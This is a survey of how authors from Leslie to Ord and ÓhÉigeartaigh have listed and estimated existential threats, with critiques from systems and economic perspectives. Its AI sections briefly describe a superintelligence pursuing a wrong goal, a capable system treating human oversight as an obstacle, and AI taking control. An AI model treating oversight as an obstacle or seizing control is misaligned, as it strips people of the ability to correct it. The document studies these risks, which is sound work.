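In the table, "dismissed" means the author considered a threat and set it aside as too unlikely, too small or too far off. "In part" means the threat might contribute to extinction but probably would not cause it alone. A dash means the threat is not listed separately.

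| Threat | Leslie 1996 | Bostrom 2002 | Rees 2003 | Posner 2004 | Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008 | Ord 2020 | ÓhÉigeartaigh 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Listed | Listed | Listed | – | Listed | Listed | In part |
| Engineered disease | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Natural disease | Listed | Listed | – | Dismissed | Listed | Listed | In part |
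| Artificial intelligence | Listed | Listed | Listed | Dismissed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Nanotechnology | Listed | Listed | Listed | Dismissed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Physics accident | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Climate change | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of biodiversity | – | Dismissed | Listed | Dismissed | – | Listed | In part |
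| Asteroid or comet | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Supervolcano | Listed | Dismissed | – | Dismissed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Exploding star | Listed | Dismissed | – | – | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Permanent tyranny | – | Listed | – | – | Listed | Listed | – |

Engineered disease, physics accidents, climate change and asteroids are on all seven lists, but the authors do not think them equally dangerous. Most authors consider a physics accident almost impossible and include it because it would leave no survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh leaves out permanent tyranny because he limits himself to extinction.

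### Bostrom's order in 2002

Bostrom tried to rank his eleven "bangs", the sudden forms of extinction, from most to least probable. He gave no figures and offered the order mainly as a starting point for discussion.

1. Someone deliberately releases self-copying machines that destroy the biosphere. Governments would find the technology hard to control, because it needs no rare materials or large factories.
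2. The great powers fight an all-out nuclear war. Nobody knew the climatic effects well, and future arms races could produce larger arsenals than the Cold War did.
3. We are living in a computer simulation, and whoever runs it shuts it down.
4. Programmers give a superintelligence the wrong goal. Asked to solve a mathematical problem, it might turn the whole solar system into a calculating device and kill the person who asked.
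5. Someone releases a genetically engineered disease. Australian researchers had recently altered a mousepox virus for use in pest control, and the result killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones.
6. Self-copying machines escape by accident, an outcome known as "grey goo". Engineers could guard against it, for instance by making the machines depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild.
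7. Something happens that nobody has foreseen.
8. A physics experiment goes wrong.
9. A natural disease spreads worldwide. Bostrom asked what would have happened if AIDS had been as contagious as the common cold.
10. An asteroid or comet hits the Earth.
11. Global warming feeds on itself until the planet resembles Venus, where the temperature is about 450 °C. Bostrom hoped that people would have the technology to stop this in time.

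He left out supervolcanoes, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts, biodiversity loss, air pollution, a gradual loss of fertility and other threats because they seemed too unlikely to end humanity. He did not give a separate argument for each one.

Later authors have reversed his order for natural disasters. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10,000 from a supervolcano and about 1 in a million from an asteroid or comet. Part of the reason is that astronomers can rule out some impacts by tracking asteroids, while volcanologists have no similar way to rule out eruptions. In 2002 Bostrom cited an estimate that a body at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, a chance of 1 in 5,000 per century. Astronomers have since worked out the paths of about 95 per cent of asteroids that size, and ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a 1 in 120,000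 chance that one will hit in the coming century.

Bostrom may still have been right about extinction. More recent evidence makes it unlikely that the eruption of Toba, in what is now Indonesia, nearly wiped out humanity 74,000 years ago, as some researchers once thought. Volcanologists doubt that any single eruption could kill everyone. Ord's figure also covers a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, which would take a much smaller disaster than extinction would.

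### Nanotechnology

In *The end is nigh* (Leslie, 1996), Leslie expected grey goo, the runaway spread of self-replicating machines, to be "another two or three centuries" away. Six years later Bostrom ranked the deliberate release of such machines above nuclear war, although nobody had come close to building one. He was writing for people who had been discussing Drexler's replicators since the 1980s, which probably helps to explain the ranking.

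Rees listed the danger of self-replicating machines in 2003 but thought it remote. The physicist Robert Park put the risk at zero in *End of the world?*, his review of Rees's book in Issues in Science and Technology. Park pointed out that bacteria already turn the matter around them into copies of themselves, and that they stop when the local food runs out. Evolution has not produced an organism that can eat almost anything in billions of years, which is good evidence that a machine able to do so would be very hard to design, though it doesn't prove that engineers never could.

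Drexler himself played down grey goo in a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix. They argued that molecular factories would not need free-living machines that copy themselves, and that building such a machine would be very difficult and bring little benefit. They still wanted a ban on these machines, but worried more about the weapons that molecular factories could make.

Their argument addresses accidents better than deliberate misuse, because someone who wants to destroy the world does not need a commercial reason to build self-copying machines. Misuse is still less likely if industry never develops these machines, because a lone attacker would have to invent them from scratch.

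Researchers at a conference in Oxford in 2008 seem to have drawn the same distinction. Their median estimates of the chance that nanotechnology would end humanity before 2100 were 5 per cent for weapons and 0.5 per cent for an accident, according to Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk*. By 2020 Ord had moved nanotechnology into a group of miscellaneous human-made risks, whose combined risk he put at 1 in 50. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions nanotechnology in one sentence, among technologies that nobody has yet developed.

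Nobody showed that Bostrom's scenario was impossible. The assembler never arrived, and researchers turned to technologies that were advancing faster.

### Artificial intelligence

Parson reports that Posner dismissed nanomachines and superintelligent machines because either would need decades of scientific progress to become a real threat. More than two decades later, that still holds for nanomachines but not for AI. In February 2026, 59 people who work on existential risk answered a survey before the Summit on Existential Security. The median respondent gave even odds that by 2033 AI would be able to do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

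The kind of disaster people feared from computers also changed. In 1996 Leslie worried about computers mainly because they helped to control nuclear weapons and ran information systems that might break down. He also mentioned AI researchers who thought it might be good if computers replaced people altogether, and he objected that such machines might not be conscious. In Bostrom's 2002 example, a machine pursues a badly chosen goal, which could cause a disaster without a war or anyone wanting humanity gone.

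Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, wrote the chapter on AI in the 2008 collection. At the Oxford conference that year, superintelligent AI tied with nanotechnology weapons at 5 per cent. In 2020, Ord put the risk from AI at 1 in 10, more than half of his total. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes how a very capable system might treat human oversight as an obstacle and then change the environment on a large scale, regardless of whether people survive. He also lists two less direct dangers, that AI will make wars more destructive and speed up other hazardous research.

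Many AI researchers take the danger seriously, although many prominent ones consider it highly unlikely. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a survey of 2,778 people who had published research on AI. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of them put the chance of human extinction or something equally bad at 10 per cent or more. That 13-point difference suggests that many respondents did not have a firm estimate.

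By 2026 some researchers were more concerned about how people would use AI that obeyed them. In the February survey, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on the danger of a small group using AI to take over, for instance by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents leaned slightly against putting more resources into work on the risk of AI itself taking over. Permanent tyranny had been on Bostrom's list since 2002, but he mentioned AI as only one of several ways to bring it about.

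### Engineered disease and mirror life

Engineered disease has ranked high on nearly every list. Leslie thought an aggressor might release a new disease after vaccinating its own people, only to find that the vaccine failed. New York Press reports that Rees considered biotechnology by far the most urgent current threat. In 2002 he bet a thousand dollars that "bioerror or bioterror" would have killed a million people by 2020. Covid-19 killed more than a million people that year, but it would count only if the virus came from a laboratory, which remains in dispute.

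Some groups have wanted to cause this kind of disaster. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that hoped to wipe out everyone except its own members, tried to make an anthrax weapon in the 1990s. The attempt failed, but the cult did kill people with nerve gas. ÓhÉigeartaigh warns that advances in biology are reducing the money, skill and equipment such a group would need.

Researchers disagree about whether an engineered disease could kill everyone. One team that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites describes a "wildfire" pandemic that stops the supply of food, water and power, and a "stealth" pandemic that infects most people before anyone falls ill. Both scenarios end in the collapse of civilisation, which some people might survive. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over the next century. The biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie judged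 extinction from this cause extremely unlikely but did not rule it out. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that Ord's figure is too high.

In December 2024 a group of leading biologists warned in *Science* about a new danger, mirror bacteria. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same form of each main type, with left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, and so do many of the viruses that infect bacteria. The biologists therefore expected mirror bacteria to evade both, spread widely and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They called for a halt to research aimed at creating such bacteria.

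Nobody has made a mirror bacterium. The warning is somewhat more credible because the paper's first author, Kate Adamala, had worked towards making mirror cells herself and gave it up. The main uncertainty is what a mirror bacterium would eat, since much of what ordinary bacteria eat would have the wrong handedness. The biologists think mirror bacteria could live on nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol.

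Like Drexler's replicators, mirror bacteria would copy themselves and spread through the biosphere without natural enemies. Park answered the fear of grey goo by pointing out that bacteria already exist and have not consumed the Earth. His answer is less reassuring about mirror bacteria, because predators and immune systems, as well as hunger, keep ordinary bacteria in check. A mirror bacterium would also be much closer than an assembler to something biologists know how to build.

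### Climate change

Climate change is on every list, but its place has varied more than the table shows. In 1996 Leslie thought it could be fatal to humanity, because warming might release methane from the land and the sea floor, which would cause more warming and make temperatures rise sharply. Bostrom listed the same process last among his "bangs" and counted moderate warming as an endurable harm.

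Posner thought the 1.4 to 5.8 °C of warming that scientists then projected for 2100 was too small to justify the cost of stopping it. He included climate change because of the risk of abrupt events, such as the loss of a major ice sheet or a runaway release of greenhouse gases. Parson objects that even the bottom of the range was twice the warming of the twentieth century, and that the top was about as large as the change between an ice age and today.

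In their introduction to the 2008 collection, Bostrom and Cirkovic wrote that climate change posed no significant risk of global catastrophe for several decades. But Rees argued in the foreword that policymakers should give most weight to the worst case, a runaway process that leaves much of the Earth uninhabitable. They could both be right, because the editors were describing the near future and Rees was thinking about what today's emissions might set off later.

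Evidence since then has made it look less likely, though still possible, that climate change could directly cause extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the UN's climate panel now expects a doubling of carbon dioxide to cause between 2.5 and 4 °C of warming, a narrower range than before. But one model predicts that at 1,300 parts per million of carbon dioxide, about three times today's level, some cooling clouds would break up, adding another 8 °C. Ord and MacAskill think direct extinction from climate change is very unlikely, and Ord puts the chance of it causing an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 1,000. Luke Kemp and colleagues reply that scientists have left the worst cases "dangerously unexplored", and that warming could make other disasters worse. The two positions are partly compatible, because Ord's figure is for catastrophes in which warming is the main cause.

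### How the authors reached their numbers

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that brought specialists in these threats together with "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events a few months or years ahead. Its results are in the table with the other best-known estimates.

| Estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | Human extinction | Five centuries | About 30% |
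| Bostrom, 2002 | Existential disaster | None stated | At least 25% |
| Rees, 2003 | End of our present civilisation | To 2100 | At least 50% |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Human extinction | To 2100 | 19% (median) |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | A century | 1 in 6 |
| Tournament, 2022 | Human extinction | To 2100 | Experts 6%, superforecasters 1% (medians) |
| Summit survey, 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment | To 2100 | 25% (median) |

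These figures cannot show whether the danger has grown since 1996, because they cover different periods and outcomes. Leslie's 30 per cent covers five centuries, while Ord's 1 in 6 covers one. If the risk stayed constant, Leslie's figure would come to about 7 per cent a century. Bostrom set no time limit, so his 25 per cent could mean a high risk this century or a small risk in each of many centuries. Rees's figure includes a collapse that most people might survive.

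Leslie's number came partly from the doomsday argument. In his February 1996 article, he wrote that he had first put the chance of extinction within five centuries at about 5 per cent, and that the argument had led him to raise it to 40. His book gave 30 per cent. The article contains no calculation, but raising 5 per cent to 40 multiplies the odds by about 13. The factor of a thousand in the earlier worked example would have taken him to 98 per cent, so he evidently gave the argument much less than its full weight.

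Bracewell complained that Leslie had described many separate dangers and then reported only what he felt "inclined to say", although actuaries have standard methods for combining risks. The complaint is fair, but those methods require a probability for each danger, and Leslie had only a guess for most of them.

Rees did not calculate his even odds. The former diplomat Crispin Tickell (2003), in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, doubted them because he had more faith in human ingenuity, a reason no more rigorous than Rees's estimate. Beard and Torres think the figure has little scientific value but credit it with drawing public and scholarly attention to the subject.

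The 2008 survey reported the median of many people's estimates rather than one person's guess. The median was 2 per cent for engineered pandemics, 0.05 per cent for natural ones, and 4 per cent for all wars together. Wikipedia repeats the advice to take these results "with a grain of salt" because the survey was limited. Its respondents had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophe.

Ord worked through the threats one at a time:

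| Cause | Ord's estimate for the next century |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human aims | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human-made dangers nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | About 1 in 10,000 |
| All other natural causes | About 1 in 10,000 |

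If the causes are independent, these figures combine to about 18 per cent, close to Ord's total of one in six. He meant the figures to show "the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability". ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Ord's total is close to the 19 per cent from the 2008 survey. The similarity is weak support, since Ord worked at the institute that ran the survey and would have known many of the same arguments.

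The tournament tested whether discussion would bring people's forecasts closer together. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams over several months, with rewards for good forecasts and persuasive reasons. Experts and superforecasters remained far apart. The median expert put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Individual answers varied much more widely. Leaving out seven people who answered zero, nine in ten answers fell between roughly one in a million and 37 per cent.

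The superforecasters' record is only a limited reason to trust them on existential risk, because they earned it on questions that resolved within a few years and resembled past events. The experts know more about the technologies, but people who already fear a danger are more likely to make a career of studying it. On one of the tournament's short-term questions, superforecasters gave about a 2 per cent chance, and experts about 9 per cent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July of that year. Both groups underestimated the speed of AI progress, the superforecasters by more, but skill at mathematics does not by itself make a system likely to kill people.

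Selection is a bigger problem in the February 2026 survey. All 59 respondents were attending a meeting about existential risk and had agreed to the publication of their answers. The organisers acknowledged that such a group probably over-represents people who already think the danger is serious. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, with the middle half between 14 and 50. Respondents also interpreted the question in different ways. One put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose power, and added that such a future might not be bad. The median of 25 per cent therefore includes some outcomes that Bostrom would not call an existential catastrophe.

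### What the numbers can show

Estimates of natural risk are the best supported by evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the survival record of humans and their close relatives to calculate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any given year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports Seth Baum's warning that this record does not show how modern civilisation, with its long supply chains, would cope with the same events. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be far below most estimates for human-made threats.

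Estimates of the risk from physics accidents can depend heavily on their assumptions. Before a new particle collider started up at Brookhaven in New York State in 2000, some people feared that it would make a "strangelet", a speck of unusual matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. Two teams set an upper limit on the risk from the survival of the Moon, which cosmic rays have struck for billions of years. Parson gives the limits as 1 in 500 million a year from one team and 1 in 500,000 from the other. The second team's alternative assumptions gave anything from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion, a ten-million-fold difference. Most physicists thought such an accident impossible, and no strangelet has appeared. People estimating the risk from AI or engineered viruses lack the well-tested theories and billions of years of evidence that these teams had.

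No one can check a forecast of extinction in time to learn from it. If humanity survives to 2100, both the expert who put the risk of extinction at 6 per cent and the superforecaster who put it at 1 per cent will have expected that outcome. The gap between these estimates hardly affects whether the subject deserves attention, since Bostrom thought in 2002 that even 1 per cent would be enough, but it matters much more to someone deciding how much freedom or money to give up for safety. The ranking of threats is somewhat more reliable than the figures, because experts and superforecasters both rated AI a more likely cause of extinction than nuclear war or engineered disease.

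## Is a list of separate threats the right way to describe the danger?

Ord's list gives each threat its own probability, and most earlier lists gave each one its own entry or chapter. Treating threats separately works well for a danger with one main cause that specialists can find and remove. Asteroids are the clearest example, because astronomers can track them and engineers could try to push a dangerous one off course.

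*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024), which first appeared in 2018, argues that humanity could also end without any such single cause. Liu and colleagues accept that a nuclear war or an engineered plague might end humanity, but they think a minor shock might too if societies had become fragile enough. They call these slow, tangled endings "boring apocalypses".

They also point out that a measure against one threat can make others worse. AI surveillance might help the police catch someone engineering a plague, but it might also help a totalitarian regime decide whom to arrest and help nuclear powers find their rivals' hidden missiles, which would weaken deterrence. Someone who judged the policy only by its effect on engineered disease would miss these other dangers.

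*Democratising Risk* similarly criticises "simplistic, threat-based models of risk assessment". This is only partly fair to Bostrom, whose list allowed for slow disasters but did not show how one threat could contribute to another. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, quotes his 2002 remark that a whimper might take a long time and still matter for policy, because near-term choices may decide whether humanity ends up there.

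### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Liu and colleagues borrow a formula from disaster studies:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is what strikes, the vulnerability is the weakness that makes it harmful, and the exposure is the contact between the two. In an earthquake, the hazard is the shaking, the vulnerability is a building that collapses, and the exposure comes from putting that building in an earthquake zone. Because risk is the product of the three, halving any one of them halves the risk, so people can make themselves safer even when they cannot reduce the hazard. Nobody has units for measuring the three on a world scale, so the formula is more useful for finding ways to reduce risk than for calculating it.

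Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it also has limits, since no way of organising society would help against the bubble of more stable space that some physicists have imagined.

They sort vulnerabilities by how they arise:

| Kind | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | People have it simply by existing | Humans need food, water and air almost constantly |
| Passive | People fail to build a defence | No government has invested enough in food for a volcanic winter |
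| Active | People build something with a weakness they should have foreseen | Much of the world depends on a few staple crops |
| Intentional | People keep a weakness on purpose | Nuclear powers keep missiles ready to launch on a warning that may be false |

Listing "nuclear war" as a single threat leaves out a choice governments make about how quickly they can launch their missiles. A government that could launch only after long checks would be less likely to start a war by accident, but its enemies might then hope to destroy its missiles before it could use them. To deter such an attack, a government accepts some danger of an accidental war.

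Some of the classifications are less convincing. Liu and colleagues classify misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend, as an intentional vulnerability, though it looks much more like a hazard. The scheme is useful for raising questions, but two careful people could easily fill in the table differently.

### Critical systems and the spread of failure

*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) instead breaks each disaster down by which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or limit it. A critical system is anything whose disruption beyond some limit would greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its present form. It might be the climate, the cells of the human body or the food supply. Failures can spread through air and water, through things that copy themselves, such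 as viruses, or through human networks such as air travel and the internet.

The idea of limits comes partly from research on "planetary boundaries", the levels of environmental change beyond which the Earth may stop being a safe place for civilisation. In 2014 Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh combined that research with the study of global catastrophe in a framework they called Boundary Risk for Humanity and Nature. Their example was disruption of the nitrogen and phosphorus cycles, on which farming depends. Crossing an environmental boundary is not itself a catastrophe for people, so they also consider how likely the change is to push civilisation past a point from which it can't recover.

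Asking about prevention separates cases that a list groups together. One pandemic might begin because a government spent too little on monitoring animal diseases, and another because a laboratory let a virus escape. Both would appear under "pandemic", but more vets would help with the first and stricter laboratory rules with the second. Avin and colleagues also cite the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, which made clear that the authorities supervising Japan's nuclear industry had also been responsible for promoting it.

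### A volcanic eruption that leads to famine

Suppose a volcano throws out a thousand cubic kilometres of ash and rock. Fine particles spread through the upper atmosphere and block sunlight, and harvests fall by half for two years. If harvests provide 12 months' food over that time and stores provide another 4, people are a third short of the 24 months' food they need.

Nobody can stop such an eruption. A volcanologist asked to deal with this entry on a list would probably study how often large eruptions happen and look for early signs of the next one. That is worth doing, but a warning is of little use to people who have made no plans. The two schemes suggest several further measures:

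| Measure | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|
| Develop foods that need no sunlight, such as mushrooms grown on dead wood | The food system depends on sunlight |
| Grow a wider range of crops | A few staples feed most people, and they may all fail together |
| Agree in advance not to ban food exports | Shortages spread through trade when exporters keep their grain |
| Plan rationing with local leaders whom people trust | People who distrust the authorities may ignore their instructions |
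| Prepare refuges with supplies | Even a small group of survivors might be able to rebuild |

These measures would involve farmers, trade ministries and town councils, which seldom appear in discussions of supervolcanoes. A good volcanologist might think of some of them too, but a list of separate threats makes it harder to see how useful they are, because several threats could cause the same famine. Avin and colleagues note that an asteroid impact, a very large eruption and a nuclear war could all cut off sunlight, so alternative foods would help after any of them.

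Ord's figures of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, 1 in 10,000 for supervolcanoes and 1 in a million for asteroids and comets give a rough idea of the difference. On the generous assumption that all of this risk comes from famine and that alternative foods would halve it, someone considering only supervolcanoes would credit these foods with lowering the risk by 1 in 20,000. For all three threats together, the reduction is about 1 in 1,800, eleven times as much.

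But defenders of lists can use the same figures to make a good reply. Ord puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10, so cutting that risk by just over 0.5 per cent of its size would achieve as much as all the alternative foods. Avin and colleagues concede that a measure does not deserve priority just because it helps with several threats, since its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each threat matter too. People who use their scheme to set priorities therefore still need the estimates that list-makers try to supply.

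### Dull dangers and dangerous people

Lists also reflect what their writers find interesting. *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit* (Kuhlemann, 2019) divides catastrophic risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones. A forum post, *a gentle introduction to risk frameworks beyond forecasting*, describes sexy risks as neat and technological, and unsexy ones as gradual, hard to study and caused by ordinary human behaviour. Kuhlemann thinks that many of the risks people call existential are sexy, and that overpopulation is the most neglected unsexy one.

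Her account of attention is plausible, since a hostile superintelligence is a more exciting subject for a book than soil erosion. It is less useful for judging danger, because a dull threat can also be survivable. Overpopulation is a doubtful main example, since the United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then begin to fall. Climate change does not fit the contrast well either, because it is gradual and driven by human behaviour, yet widely known.

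Torres has pointed out another gap in these lists, which name weapons but seldom the people who would use them. In papers from 2016 onwards, Torres distinguished the tool from the agent and asked what sort of person or group would press a "doomsday button" if one were within reach. The candidates include apocalyptic cults, a few extreme environmentalists, people who think ending all suffering would justify ending all life, and lone killers with private grudges. Most terrorists would not press it, because they want territory or power in a world that still exists. Torres also distinguished deliberate attacks from errors, which well-meaning scientists can make.

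Suppose one person in a million would use such a weapon in any given year. If 10,000 people can build one, the chance that somebody will use it is about 1 per cent a year. If a million people can, it is about 63 per cent. A list of technologies leaves out how many people could build the weapon and what share of them would use it, and these call for different responses. Limiting who can get the tools doesn't require knowing who is dangerous, while looking for dangerous people means watching many harmless ones.

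### Decisive and accumulative risk from AI

The argument about lists is most developed in work on AI. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent machine taking control. Ord described existential catastrophe in general this way, as "a single decisive event". Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken society over time until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

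Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. Fake videos and targeted propaganda have ruined public debate, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments are too distrusted to restore order, and they drift into wars. To guard against decisive risks, she wants central control of the most advanced AI. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that watch different parts of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators do.

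The story is less gradual than the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh says that a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened society, but the story's attack on three continents at once would be a disaster even in a healthy one. She also answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She says the modern world is so closely connected that a failure in one place can reach everywhere, as Covid-19 did. That explains how a collapse could become worldwide, but not why it would be permanent, and most economies recovered from Covid-19 within a few years.

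In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* (2025), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses banking to show why accumulative risk is hard to notice. For decades banks held less and less cash in reserve, and a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures alarmed nobody until the whole system was fragile. She doubts that a precautionary rule would prevent this kind of buildup. If regulators forbade any step that adds one percentage point or more to the risk of extinction, companies could still take a hundred steps that each add a twentieth of a point, raising the risk by five points in total.

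The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that regulators should look at the running total, which in this example would reach the limit at the twentieth step, and account for how each step makes later ones harder to avoid. They admit that it is difficult in practice to know when the total has reached the limit. They add that the speed of a disaster does not determine its outcome. AI systems might gather power slowly and then kill everyone, while a sudden nuclear war might leave people alive but barely able to feed themselves.

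Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people hardly fight back in these gradual scenarios. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens do resist surveillance, but this only leads governments to watch them more closely. Jedlička points to the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. He expects conflict over AI to change how the technology develops, perhaps before it is very advanced. That is a good reason to doubt that disaster would arrive smoothly, but a weaker reason to expect safety. The machine-breakers lost, and Cappelen and colleagues observe that labour unrest has usually delayed automation rather than stopped it.

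### Can slow harms end in extinction?

Slow harms seem unlikely to kill everyone by themselves. A collapse that killed 99.9 per cent of people would leave eight million, about as many as lived on Earth when farming began. As the population fell, the survivors would need less food and fewer of the systems that had failed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore treats extinction as a separate question from catastrophe.

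History supports the systems view less than some systems researchers suppose. Avin and colleagues use Easter Island as an example of a society that cut down its palms and then lost its food supply. In 2024 Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues reported in *Nature* that DNA from fifteen islanders showed no sign of a population collapse before Europeans arrived. Even the collapses that historians accept were local, and people survived them.

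Slow paths are more plausible for existential catastrophes that people survive. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes such a path, which requires no collapse. As AI takes over work, culture and government, institutions stop depending on people and gradually stop serving them. This arrangement could last because everything would keep working, except that people would have lost their influence. It is therefore a more plausible example of a permanent loss than Kasirzadeh's blackout, after which survivors could start again.

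### Lists and systems together

Neither scheme yields forecasts. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, a rare attempt to add numbers, projects 19 indicators of growth or decline to 2075 under five scenarios. Such projections show what would follow from their assumptions, but no one can yet check those assumptions. It is also tempting to explain everything afterwards, calling a society resilient because it survived a shock or fragile because it fell.

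Vredenburgh's example suggests a way round this. Since the financial crisis, central banks have run stress tests, which check in advance whether a bank has enough capital to survive a particular shock. A government could test in the same way whether it could feed its people if imports stopped for six months. Officials could act on the answer, and it could be proved wrong, though it would not give the probability of human extinction.

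List-makers have adopted parts of the systems approach. *What could go wrong?*, a review of catastrophe lists, describes a 2023 report for the United Nations disaster office that selects hazards by their potential to escalate when they combine with certain vulnerabilities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts decisive and accumulative risks under separate headings.

Ord had already included indirect causes in *The Precipice*. He calls anything that raises the total danger an existential "risk factor", even if it could not destroy humanity's potential itself. His main example is war between great powers. He guessed that about a tenth of all existential risk this century would disappear if people knew that no such war would happen. A tenth of his one-in-six total is about 1.7 per cent, roughly seventeen times his estimate for nuclear war as a direct cause.

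## Why did Bostrom and others say that states must act together?

Preventing a war between great powers requires at least two governments to cooperate. In 2002 Bostrom argued that many other existential risks also require governments to act together, for two reasons. First, safety from extinction is a public good, so each country has a reason to let others pay for it. Second, a ban on some technologies protects nobody unless every country obeys it. These reasons support different kinds of cooperation, since getting states to share a cost is much easier than getting every state to obey a rule.

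### Who pays for a benefit that everyone gets?

A company that could deflect asteroids would struggle to make money from it, because people who refused to pay would be as safe as those who paid. A government can fund the work through taxes, but it answers to its own citizens. Even the United States has only about 4 per cent of the world's people, so an American government that considers only Americans will ignore most of the lives it could save.

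People not yet born would benefit too, and they can't pay anyone. Andrew Leigh, an economist and government minister, makes this argument in the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Leigh points out that the unborn also cannot vote, buy insurance or sue for damages. He adds that markets favour the wrong inventions, because a firm keeps much of the profit from a more capable AI system, while much of the benefit of a safeguard goes to rivals and later generations.

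How much the unborn add to the case depends on the discount rate. Economists often use rates of 3 to 5 per cent a year. At 5 per cent, Leigh notes, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives five hundred years from now, which few people would accept. But without discounting, Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives implies that cutting the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000 saves 10<sup>12</sup> lives in expectation. At $10 million a life, that is worth tens of thousands of times the world's annual output.

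Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, object that this kind of reasoning would have governments impose extreme sacrifices on people now alive for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would vote out any government that tried. They suggest considering only what safety is worth to the present generation.

### What safety is worth to one country

Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's chance of dying falls by the same amount. The US Department of Transportation values a life saved at $7 million to $16.5 million. Agencies infer such figures from choices like the extra pay that workers want for dangerous jobs. If a life saved is valued at $10 million, the measure is worth $1,000 to each person.

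| Who counts | Lives saved, in expectation | Value | Worth $10 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country of 5.5 million | 550 | $5.5 billion | No |
| The United States, 340 million | 34,000 | $340 billion | Yes |
| The world, 8 billion | 800,000 | $8 trillion | Yes |

The United States would get back 34 times what it spent, even if no other country contributed and the calculation left out future generations. The small country would lose by paying alone, so it is better off letting the United States pay. This free-riding does little harm here, because the measure goes ahead anyway.

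Free riding does more harm when two large countries could each pay for the measure. China has about 1.4 billion people, so even if its government valued a life at a tenth of the American figure, the measure would be worth $140 billion to it. Each country would gain by paying, but would gain more by waiting for the other to pay.

If reducing the risk by another 1 in 10,000 cost $1 trillion, or $125 for each person in the world, no country would pay for it alone, although it would be worth $8 trillion to everyone together. Even that $8 trillion is too high, because it assumes that people with much less to spend would pay as much for safety as Americans would. Someone who would pay only $50 for the same safety loses by paying $125, so rich countries would have to pay more than an equal share. In 2002 Bostrom called for an institution that would divide such costs fairly or, failing that, any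 system that would supply close to the right amount of protection.

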